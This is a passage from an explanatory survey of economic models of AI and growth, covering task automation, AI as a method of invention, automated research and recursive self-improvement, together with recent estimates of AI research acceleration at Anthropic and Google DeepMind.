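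Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now and build on nearly a hundred times as much land. They conclude that neither limit rules out a period of explosive growth. But an economy that grows by 30% a year becomes a hundred times as large in under 18 years. Unless output per hectare also rose greatly, it would run out of land within a generation. Their argument therefore mainly supports a temporary, though unprecedented, surge in growth.

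Some processes may be hard to improve, however capable machines become. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about $10^{11}$ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and are limited by the laws of thermodynamics. If output needs both, growth depends more on improvements in power plants.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with a model in which research is also automated. In the version where AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. In the other version, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

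The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can do the last few per cent of tasks. If people must always do 3% of them, growth in the first version eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. Income follows almost the same path in both cases for about 75 years, so nobody could tell during that time whether the economy was heading for near-stagnation or an explosion.

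Charles Jones takes a similar position in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He thinks faster growth is distinctly possible, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites his observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

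Critics mostly accept the mechanism but dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented, because it expects automation to come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. The historical estimates cannot settle the disagreement because they are based on machines that always left much of the work to people.

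### Helping users and replacing them

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's chip and Zeira's machines both raise output through a feedback loop. The chip's loop multiplies an initial rise in quality by $1/(1-m)$, where $m$ measures how strongly the producer and its users respond to each other. In Zeira's model, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more capital. That capital raises output by another $\alpha$%, and so on, for a total rise of $1/(1-\alpha)$%. Zeira's loop can continue after users have run out of ideas for the technology, because each round requires only investment, whereas each round of the chip's loop requires a new invention.

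Complementarity has opposite effects in the two kinds of model. In the earlier models, a better chip makes its users' own research more valuable, which strengthens growth. In the task models, better machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but the scarcity of that work holds back output even as it raises wages. An economy gets the full benefit of replacing labour only when the technology no longer depends on its users, although that dependence was part of the original definition of a general-purpose technology.

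A technology can both replace labour and improve production in other ways. The electric motor took over work from people who had hauled loads by hand and gave managers a reason to redesign the factory. A language model that drafts a contract replaces some of a lawyer's work and helps with the rest. For a permanent rise in the growth rate, the models with σ below 1 require the share of work replaced to keep growing until almost none is left for people, whereas the original framework did not require that share to grow.

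## 2018 onward: AI as a tool that helps human researchers

AI could raise growth without replacing anyone, by making researchers better at inventing. AI would then be a method of invention. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, trace this concept to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1925 that the nineteenth century's greatest invention was the method of invention. The standard example comes from Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn.

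### From hybrid corn to deep learning

Corn breeders had concentrated on self-fertilisation, which gave them increasingly specialised natural varieties. Once they had worked out the rules for crossing varieties, they switched to double-cross hybridisation, a technique that let them breed corn for many different localities and also worked on other crops. Breeders kept producing new varieties with it for a long time, whereas a single new variety would have helped only the farmers who could grow it.

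In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2019, circulated in 2018), Cockburn, Henderson and Stern applied the idea to deep learning, the kind of AI in which many-layered neural networks learn from data. One of their examples is Atomwise, a start-up that trained neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. Unlike older research software, these networks did not need anyone to write down the rules of chemistry for them, though no drug found this way had yet reached the market.

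In the idea production function, a method of invention raises research productivity, $\delta$, while a general-purpose technology gives its users a reason to increase research effort, $R$. The microscope, a method of invention, made biologists better at biology. The electric motor, a general-purpose technology, gave factory owners a reason to redesign their factories but did not make them better designers. One technology can do both, as shown in this table of examples from Cockburn and colleagues and Bontadini and colleagues.

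| | Few uses | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| Not a method of invention | Industrial robots, the Bessemer converter for making steel | Steam, electricity, self-driving vehicles |
| Method of invention | Hybrid corn, software for reading brain scans | Computers and communications, deep learning |

Economists sort technologies into the table's categories by judgement, and they don't all agree. In Schaefer and colleagues' model, for instance, every general-purpose technology is also a method of invention. Computers are in the same category as deep learning, and their spread through laboratories over half a century did not permanently raise American growth above its old rate, which is a reason to doubt that deep learning will.

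Cockburn and colleagues studied scientific papers and patents on AI from 1990 to 2015 and found that research on learning systems shifted rapidly towards applications after 2009. This shift supports the claim that deep learning is a general-purpose technology, but it provides little evidence on whether the scientists who used it discovered more. Cockburn and colleagues describe much of their argument as speculative, and it contains no growth model.

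They also see two reasons why a good research tool might do less than it could. First, its maker can rarely collect much from the inventors who use it later, so firms invest too little in such tools. Second, deep learning needs large amounts of data, so a company with the best data in its field has a lasting advantage and a reason not to share that data. This leaves researchers elsewhere with a weaker tool.

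### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI most resembles the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. They use the light bulb as an example of an invention with only a level effect. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, represents general-purpose technologies because it kept improving and led to further innovations such as the redesigned factory. The microscope represents methods of invention. They conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

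*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, the 2026 journal version by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, presents their most recent evidence, which shows that adoption is growing but uneven. A Census Bureau survey found that about 17% of American firms were using AI in March 2026, up from about 9% in mid-2025. McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025, but large corporations dominate its survey. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, though only 13% used it daily.

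The case for follow-on innovation is stronger. ChatGPT was itself a follow-on innovation, since it let ordinary people use models that had previously required some programming. Others include coding assistants and agents that can edit and test software or handle a clinic's insurance claims. The evidence that the technology keeps improving is stronger still. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months up to 2024, and the price of a unit of computing on graphics chips fell by 24% a year between 2007 and 2024.

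For the comparison with the microscope, they use three indicators:

- American patents related to AI rose by about 50% after 2017 and stayed at the higher level.
- Scientists and programmers account for a much larger share of the prompts people send to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than of employment.
- Since 2023, about 60 public companies per quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research on their conference calls.

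These figures measure how much people research AI, use it in research or talk about it, but not whether a given research effort now produces more. Most of the rise in patents also came before ChatGPT, and a patent on an AI technique is a result of research and doesn't show that research has become easier.

Early versions of Baily and colleagues' paper cited more direct evidence, a 2024 study that purported to show AI greatly speeding up the discovery of new materials. They dropped it after the author's university and leading researchers in the field questioned whether the work was genuine. In the September 2025 version, they wrote that credible evidence on AI's effect on the efficiency of scientific research would be a timely contribution, which implies that they had not found any.

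They also list several obstacles. Many firms will have to reorganise before they benefit. The payoff may be slow. Engineers understood the basics of the modern computer by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came some fifty years later. The heavy spending on data centres may turn out to be excessive. Long-run growth faces a further obstacle, because earlier kinds of machine learning already contribute to productivity growth and their contribution may be fading. If so, generative AI would have to replace that contribution before it could raise growth, much as electricity and the computer seem to have replaced older sources of growth in the twentieth century.

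### What "long-lasting" means

The 2026 version calls the effects of general-purpose technologies and methods of invention on growth "long-lasting", which could mean thirty years or forever. It can't mean forever for the dynamo, because Baily and colleagues explain the dynamo's longer effect as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, each of which ends when adoption is complete.

Suppose a new technology leads to one follow-on innovation a year for 30 years, and each adds 1% to productivity, spread over five years. From the fifth year, five innovations are spreading at once, so growth is one percentage point higher. It stays there until year 30 and returns to its old rate by year 35. Productivity ends up about 35% higher, which is a level effect even though the faster growth would last for much of most people's careers.

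Baily and colleagues make a stronger claim for methods of invention, which they say bring a "sustained increase in productivity growth" by lowering the cost of research. A one-time fall in that cost sustains faster growth only if φ is 1, and they present no evidence about φ. Their conclusions are more cautious. In the September 2025 version, they conclude that generative AI will raise the level of productivity, and that its contribution to growth depends on how fast the economy reaches that level. In the 2026 version, they expect higher productivity growth but do not say for how long.

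To show that the effect is permanent, they would first need evidence that AI makes researchers more productive, and then a reason why the gain in growth does not wear off. A φ of 1 would be one such reason. Another would be a research tool that never stops improving. If research productivity rises by a constant percentage $q$ every year and research effort grows at rate $n$, then for φ below 1 the idea production function gives long-run growth of

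$$g=\frac{n+q}{1-\phi}$$

If φ is 0.5, the tool would have to make research 0.5% more productive every year to raise growth from 2% to 3%, which sounds achievable. If φ is −2, the required gain is 3% a year, which means making researchers more than four times as productive over 50 years and then continuing at the same pace. In both cases, growth returns to 2% if the improvement stops.

This is probably the best argument available to Baily and colleagues, because constant improvement is the property of generative AI that they document most convincingly. But their evidence comes from chips and training costs. Computing got cheaper at a similar pace throughout the 2010s, when American labour productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year. A tool can evidently improve very fast without raising its users' productivity nearly as quickly.

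### An estimate for the United States and Europe

Bontadini and colleagues quantify the idea. They divide the economy into an upstream sector, which produces commercial knowledge such as software, designs and research results, and a downstream sector, which uses that knowledge to make everything else. A company that develops facial-recognition software is upstream, and an airport that uses it to check passengers is downstream. Many firms do both kinds of work.

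In Bontadini and colleagues' model, AI raises labour productivity in two ways. The production effect comes from upstream firms getting more knowledge out of the same labour and capital. It equals those firms' TFP growth times their share of the economy. The use effect comes from firms throughout the economy using more software and other knowledge per worker. AI counts as a method of invention because the upstream sector also uses its own products, though Bontadini and colleagues prefer "innovation" to "invention" because they think AI helps with marketing and logistics as well as science.

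They expect AI to matter sooner than steam did because the upstream sector is already large. Steam engine production reached 4% of British GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared, while software is already at about 4% in some economies. Between 1760 and 1800, the steam industry was so small that it added only 0.01 percentage points a year to growth. This is a good reason to expect a faster surge, but it doesn't indicate whether the surge will end.

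American labour productivity grew by 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024. In one growth-accounting estimate, software contributed 0.4 percentage points in the earlier period and 1.0 in the later one, and this 0.6-point increase made up half of the acceleration. About a third of software's contribution in the later period came from producing software, and the rest came from using it.

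They take this as a sign that AI already shows up in the productivity statistics, but they measured the contribution of all software. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, when most of the later period was over. Part of the change may also come from how prices are measured, because official American data have adjusted the price of cloud services for quality since 2016, and the industries they count as software include cloud companies. They accept that only further research could give a definitive answer.

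For the long run, they calculate how much faster productivity grows if upstream TFP permanently outpaces TFP in the rest of the economy:

$$\text{extra growth}=\left(\omega+\frac{s_R}{s_L}\right)\times\text{upstream advantage}$$

Here $\omega$ is the upstream sector's share of output, $s_R$ is the share of income going to owners of knowledge capital, and $s_L$ is labour's share. The first term in the bracket is the production effect and the second is the use effect. For the United States, they set $\omega$ and $s_R$ at 0.15 and $s_L$ at 0.6, so the bracket is 0.4. An upstream advantage of 2.5 percentage points therefore raises annual growth by 1 point. For Europe, with a smaller upstream sector and an advantage of 1 point, the gain is about 0.3 points.

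The figure of 2.5 points is based on recent TFP growth in the software industries, which exceeded that of American business as a whole by 2.1 points a year between 2012 and 2017 and by 4.7 points a year between 2017 and 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole increase in this gap to generative AI, and assume that the increase will last and apply to all commercial knowledge, not just software. If the same increase applied only to a sector making up 5% of the economy, roughly the size of software, the American gain would be 0.33 points instead of 1.

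The last of these assumptions makes the result a growth effect. The equation describes a steady state, so a permanent upstream advantage produces permanently faster growth. If the advantage lasted ten years and then disappeared, American productivity would end up about 10% higher and growth would return to its old rate. Ten years of data would fit both cases equally well. The model has no equation for how existing knowledge affects new discoveries, so it gives no reason to prefer one case to the other.

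### Forecasts of a limited effect

Several forecasts give much smaller numbers, using a formula from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*:

$$\text{gain in TFP}=\text{share of GDP in affected tasks}\times\text{average cost saving}$$

The Penn Wharton Budget Model applies the formula in steps. AI could do about 40% of the work in the American economy, measured by wages, but using it would be worthwhile for only 23% of that work, so AI affects a little under 10% of GDP. The forecasters expect this share to rise to around 15%, and labour cost savings on these tasks to rise from 25% to 40%. If labour accounts for about 60% of the cost, the formula gives a gain of 3.6%, close to their forecast of 3.7% for 2075.

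The table compares the results. Acemoglu's figure comes from Apollo Academy's literature summary, *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). Bontadini and colleagues report the OECD calculation. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports the US Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 forecast.

| | Estimated effect of AI | Kind of effect | Where the result comes from |
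|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP 0.7% higher after ten years | Level effect | Assumption |
| OECD calculation | TFP about 1.8% higher after ten years | Level effect | Assumption |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | TFP 3.7% higher by 2075 | Level effect, plus a growth effect of less than 0.04 points a year | Assumption, plus a calculation from industry trends |
| Congressional Budget Office | TFP growth 0.1 points a year higher for ten years | Not specified | The forecast covers only ten years |
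| Bontadini and colleagues | Labour productivity growth up to 1 point a year higher in the US, 0.3 in Europe | Growth effect | Assumption |

(Bontadini and colleagues quote Acemoglu's estimate as 0.12 points a year instead of 0.07, presumably because they report labour productivity instead of TFP.)

Acemoglu's formula can only produce a level effect. Both of its terms are fractions, so the gain stops growing once firms have automated every task worth automating and made every saving. Even with far higher numbers in the formula, growth would return to its old rate. Acemoglu estimates the size of the gain but assumes that it eventually stops growing. He says he does not consider how AI might change the process of science, and the Penn Wharton forecast also leaves out effects on innovation. These forecasts are therefore no evidence against a growth effect through research.

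The size of the level effect is also less certain than forecasts with decimal places make it look. Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton forecasters start from the same 2024 ratings of which tasks AI can do, yet he finds that AI could do 20% of the work and they find 40%. They differ mainly because Acemoglu left out a category of tasks that the original study rated as between 50% and 90% automatable, having read its score of 0.5 as exactly 50%. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so the true level effect is probably larger than either forecast.

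Penn Wharton's small growth effect is the only result in the table that the forecasters did not build in directly. It arises because the industries that gain most from AI, such as software, already have faster productivity growth, and AI makes them a larger part of the economy. The effect is permanent only if these industries keep their lead forever. Baumol's cost disease could even turn it negative by shrinking these industries' share of spending. In a broader OECD study, *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2024) call AI's long-run effect on productivity uncertain. They think AI's ability to speed up research and improve itself may set it apart from earlier general-purpose technologies.

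In his 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson does not forecast how large or lasting AI's effect will be. He compares AI with past technologies, whose booms lasted a decade or two. This comparison, based on history rather than a formula, suggests a temporary surge, but it is informative only if AI resembles those technologies.

Syverson also doubts that AI started the current pickup in American productivity, which began when investment in AI was still small. Industries that use more AI have contributed more to the pickup, but the link is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, because its productivity growth has accelerated a lot even though it uses little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson admits that dropping an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern is statistically risky.

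Even a clear change in the figures could mislead, because of what Syverson and his co-authors call the productivity J-curve. When a firm pays employees to reorganise its work around AI, it is making an investment that will raise output for years. Statisticians count the wages for this work as a cost but do not count the new organisation as output, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, the reorganisation raises output, and measured productivity grows too fast because statisticians do not count the earlier investment as an input. For past technologies, the period of understated productivity could last well over a decade. An economy could therefore show its fastest measured growth long after AI had spread widely, when a permanent rise in the growth rate would start to look convincing.

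## 2017 onward: AI that does research and improves itself

A research tool still needs researchers, and in the long run their number depends on population. If machines did the research themselves, more knowledge would raise output, more output would pay for more machines, and those machines would produce more knowledge. Aghion and colleagues extended their task model of production to research to work out when this loop changes the long-run growth rate.

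### Machines in the idea production function

Machines already do part of the work of sequencing genomes, analysing data and solving equations. In a simple version of the model, research combines capital, $K$, with researchers, $R$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta K^{\beta}R^{1-\beta}A^{\phi}$$

Here β is the share of research tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. (It is unrelated to the β in Solow's equation.)

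Suppose that technology augments labour in production, so a 1% rise in $A$ does as much for output as a 1% larger workforce. On a balanced growth path, knowledge and income per person then both grow at a rate $g$, while total output and capital grow at $g+n$, where $n$ is the growth rate of the population and of the number of researchers. Research inputs together grow at

$$\beta(g+n)+(1-\beta)n=n+\beta g$$

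Knowledge grows at a constant rate only if this equals $(1-\phi)g$, the rate at which the required research effort rises. Solving for $g$ gives

$$g=\frac{n}{1-\phi-\beta}$$

The table shows long-run growth of income per person when population grows by 1% a year.

| Share of research that machines do (β) | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
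| 0.5 | accelerates | 2% | 0.7% |
| 0.75 | accelerates | 4% | 0.8% |
| 1 | accelerates | accelerates | 1% |

If φ is 0.5, raising β, the share of research done by machines, from 0 to 0.25 permanently doubles the growth rate, even if machines never take over another task. If β reaches 0.5, the denominator of the growth-rate formula is zero, so no constant rate exists and growth accelerates. A better microscope, which raises δ, has only a level effect at the same φ. Research machines have a growth effect because their number grows as the economy does.

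At a φ of −1, though, even complete automation of research only raises growth from 0.5% to 1%. New machines arrive faster, but each discovery makes the next one so much harder that most of the extra effort only offsets the added difficulty. Estimates from individual industries put φ below 1 and often below 0, so the right-hand column may be more realistic. All the constant rates in the table are multiples of population growth, so they would fall to zero if population stopped growing.

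### The condition for acceleration

Automating production makes the loop stronger, because each discovery then pays for more machines. With production given by $Y=A^{\eta}K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, where η measures how much knowledge raises output, Aghion and colleagues show that growth explodes if

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{\beta}{1-\phi}>1$$

The left-hand fraction is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when knowledge rises by 1%, and the right-hand fraction is the percentage by which knowledge eventually rises when capital rises by 1%. Their product measures how much of an initial gain comes back after one trip round the loop. The responses of the chipmaker and its users also had to multiply to at least 1 for growth to last. When technology augments labour, $\eta = 1-\alpha$ and the condition reduces to $\beta > 1-\phi$.

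The next table gives the share of research that machines must do before growth accelerates, with a growing population and η fixed at two thirds.

| Share of production tasks that machines do (α) | φ = 0.5 | φ = −1 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 50% | impossible | impossible |
| 2/3 | 25% | 100% | impossible |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 30% | 45% |

Growth can therefore accelerate with enough automation in factories and offices, even if ideas rapidly become harder to find. This doesn't require machines to do everything.

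Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any date, as when machines do all production and technology keeps improving at a steady pace. In the other, income becomes infinite by a certain date, which happens when machines do all research and φ is above 0.

A simplified equation gives a feel for the dates. If knowledge itself takes the place of capital in fully automated research, growth starting at a rate $g_0$ becomes infinite after $1/(\phi g_0)$ years. At 2% growth and a φ of 0.5 that is 100 years, and at a φ of 0.1 it is 500. For the first half of the wait, growth only doubles, from 2% to 4% in either case. An economy on its way to an explosion could therefore look, for several decades, like one with an ordinary growth effect. (Income cannot really become infinite. The date marks the point by which something outside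 the model must have become scarce.)

### Research tasks that stay with people

The formulas so far assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research tasks, which means that plenty of computing can make up for a shortage of human judgement. Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity below 1 is the natural case, for the same reason as in production. In that case, capital accumulates until the remaining human tasks limit the whole research process.

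In that case, automating some research tasks and then stopping has only a level effect if φ is below 1. If the elasticity is 1/2 and machines take over half of the tasks that researchers still do, the same people can concentrate on half as many tasks, and effective research effort eventually quadruples. Knowledge ends up 16 times as high as it would have been without the automation if φ is 0.5, and twice as high if φ is −1, but its growth returns to the old rate.

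Growth stays higher if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year. If that fraction is 1%, with the same elasticity, effective research effort grows by an extra 2% a year, as it would with a tool that made researchers 2% more productive every year. If φ is 0.5, this raises growth from 2% to 6%. If φ is −1, growth rises only to 1%, the rate that complete automation would give, because the economy grows too slowly to supply enough machines and they become the scarce input.

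People may also lose the incentive to do their part of the research. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe innovations that each replace the last and take two steps, one that machines can do and one that needs human researchers. If machines finish their step almost instantly, the next innovation arrives so soon that the inventor earns nothing from the current one. Nobody then pays for the human step, and growth tapers off. Governments might avoid this problem by funding the human step, since they can pay for research that earns no profit.

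Checking results could be one of the tasks that people still do. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) models automated research and includes the cost of validating new knowledge as one of several frictions that keep growth from becoming unbounded.

### A chip that helps design the next chip

Self-improvement is a narrower loop than the one through the whole economy, and a small change to the chip example of 1992 can represent it. What follows is an illustration, not part of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. The users' rule is still $T=10+0.5z$. The producer's rule, after the discovery that made quality cheaper, gets an extra term:

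$$z_{\text{next}}=13+0.5\,T+e\,z$$

The number $e$ measures how much the current chip's quality adds directly to the next chip's quality, for example because engineers use the current chip to design the next. Putting the users' rule into the producer's gives $z_{\text{next}}=18+(0.25+e)\,z$.

| Round | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 23 | 33 | 38 | 39 |
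| 5 | 24 | 60 | 110 | 125 |
| 10 | 24 | 69 | 200 | 259 |
| 20 | 24 | 72 | 380 | 648 |
| 50 | 24 | 72 | 920 | 3,998 |

Without self-improvement, quality stops at 24, as before. At an $e$ of 0.5 it stops at 72, which is still a level effect, though a much larger one. At 0.75 quality gains 18 in every round, so its percentage growth falls towards zero. At 0.8 its growth rate tends to 5% a round. The 0.75 and 0.8 cases would be hard to tell apart in the first five rounds.

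Growth still depends on the users when $e$ is 0.8. If they stopped responding and kept their technology at 20, quality would stop rising at 115. Neither self-improvement nor the feedback through users is strong enough to sustain growth alone here, but together they are. An AI company whose models help both its customers and its own engineers has both kinds of feedback.

Growth in the last column falls towards 5% instead of accelerating, because the rules are straight lines. For acceleration, a 1% better chip would have to make the next one more than 1% better. Aghion and colleagues write this stronger assumption as

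$$\frac{dA_c}{dt}=A_c^{\,1+\omega}$$

where $A_c$ is the machines' ability at cognitive tasks. If ω is above 0, ability becomes infinite in a finite time. If ω is 0 it grows at a constant rate, and below 0 its growth fades. The explosion is thus a consequence of the sign of ω, and self-improvement as such does not determine that sign.

### Search and physical limits

One reason ω might be negative is that good ideas run out. Economists have two explanations for why research gets harder. One is that people need ever longer to learn what others already know, a problem that a machine able to absorb far more knowledge than a person may avoid. The other is that researchers have found the easy ideas first, in which case a machine would face the same shortage. Aghion and colleagues compare this second case to fishing in a pond, where AI may improve the fishermen without changing what there is to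 catch.

Even unlimited intelligence would not necessarily make the economy grow without limit. Aghion and colleagues separate cognitive tasks from physical ones and consider how superintelligence could affect growth through production and through research. The effect through production is modest as long as goods require physical work as well as thought. The effect through research could be much larger if superintelligent machines found ways to improve physical tasks at an ever faster rate, which assumes that such improvements exist. If the laws of nature limit the productivity of an essential physical task, as thermodynamics limits the efficiency of an engine, intelligence can bring the economy to that limit sooner but not past it.

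Experiments also take time. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop, six of them spent on trials in patients. If a machine did all the thinking instantly, the trials would still take six years, so development would be only 1.7 times as fast unless the machine also made some of the trials unnecessary. By contrast, a researcher can test a new program within hours or days and then copy it at almost no cost, so AI research is a likely place for a research loop to start, if one starts at all.

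### Models of AI research

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes some economic models of that loop in which AI advances as much in months as it would in many years at the current rate. The argument usually starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Software that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles effective compute without any new chips.

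In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR uses such a model to estimate how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at an AI company. Only the software part has accelerated, so it must have more than doubled, to perhaps 2.5 to 3 times its old pace. Software research also needs computing power for experiments, and if experiments and labour matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which further raises the labour needed. Cotra estimates a speedup of about tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

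The last step of her argument is equivalent to assuming that φ is below 1. Suppose software improvements normally halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, and AI triples that pace once but gets no better at research afterwards. Within a year, the threefold speed-up shrinks to 1.7-fold if φ is 0.5, or to 1.3-fold if φ is 0. AI therefore has to keep getting better at research to sustain the faster pace. Diminishing returns that would take decades to show in the whole economy appear within months in AI research, because knowledge accumulates so fast there.

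Whether it can do so without more chips depends on φ again. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and software that is 1% more efficient lets the same chips do 1% more of it. With Cotra's equal weights on labour and experiments, progress accelerates on a fixed number of chips only if φ in AI research is above 0.5. Otherwise software efficiency grows at

$$\frac{\text{growth of computing power}}{1-\phi-0.5}$$

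which is the earlier formula with chips in place of people and a β of 0.5. At a φ of 0, software would improve twice as fast as the stock of chips grows, and progress would slow down if companies could no longer afford to build data centres at the same pace.

The equal weights also rest on the assumption, which Cotra calls very simple, that more labour can always make up for fewer experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 1/2, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress, so a 2.5-fold rise would be impossible. Evidence that AI has tripled that pace would therefore count against a tight limit from computing power, unless AI also gets more out of each experiment.

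### Measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of the speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from August to October, interviewed employees and examined internal data. The central measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmark tests into one number to track how well the models do on well-specified tasks.

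According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

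METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to its start in late 2025. New techniques can produce a similar jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

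Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help competitors. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), reads the report as showing no bottleneck strong enough to prevent further acceleration. That may be right, but readers have to trust METR on this. METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its team had not expected a speed-up this large.

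The low end of METR's range would also not settle the question of computing power. For progress to run at 1.3 times the old pace, software would need to improve only about 1.5 times as fast. Three or four times the labour could achieve that even with an elasticity of 1/2.

The headline figure describes a year of faster progress but does not prove that the progress is self-reinforcing. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers see early signs of it. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Up to October 2026, that would have looked much the same as a doubling that later fades, or one that lasts only while Anthropic finds new ways to use its models. Still, if φ in AI research is anywhere near the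 values above, a one-time improvement would already have lost much of its effect, so progress that stayed twice as fast for a whole year would mean that AI's contribution grew during that year.

### Self-reports and amounts of code

Other evidence from the same period measures how much researchers get done, and the results vary widely. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant estimated that AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People finish more when work gets easier, but some of the extra work is worth less. Participants thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026.

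Such answers are weak evidence on their own. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions. The twelvefold gain that Cotra cites is also self-reported.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagree, estimates that this makes a researcher more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The size of the gain depends on why researchers write more code. If research always needs code and other work in the same proportion, eight times the code means eight times the research. If researchers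 use more code because it has become easier to produce, and coding is half of their work, they produce about 2.8 times as much research.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, the other large laboratory with published evidence, reached a different conclusion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some components. People remained involved in the work.

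Seven weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

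The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The October report assessed whether the whole research process had sped up, while Kavukcuoglu described what contributed to recent models and how quickly they came out. AI can be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, if it replaces other sources of progress. Four releases in five weeks are also weak evidence of how much better each model is. The October report is better evidence on whether research has sped up, because Google set out to assess that question, though the report came out before the last of those releases.

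### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

AI could also ease the limit from computing power by choosing better experiments. If a laboratory learns twice as much from each experiment, it has, in effect, twice the computing power for research. With Cotra's equal weights, that alone would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast.

However, if AI chose experiments well but seldom invented new methods, invention would remain a scarce human task and would limit research when the elasticity is below 1.

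Such a limit might not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. If a test no longer separates good models from better ones, it cannot show how close machines are to taking over the tasks that people still do.

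### From faster AI to faster economic growth

None of these measurements measures output. A benchmark index can rise twice as fast without changing how the models' users work, and METR considers the link between its index and broader real-world ability uncertain. American productivity figures for 2026 show no clear shift to high growth.

Part of the explanation is that AI companies research AI, while growth in the whole economy also depends on research in other fields. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers in chemistry and agriculture may not benefit in proportion, because chemists still have to wait for reactions and plant breeders for harvests.

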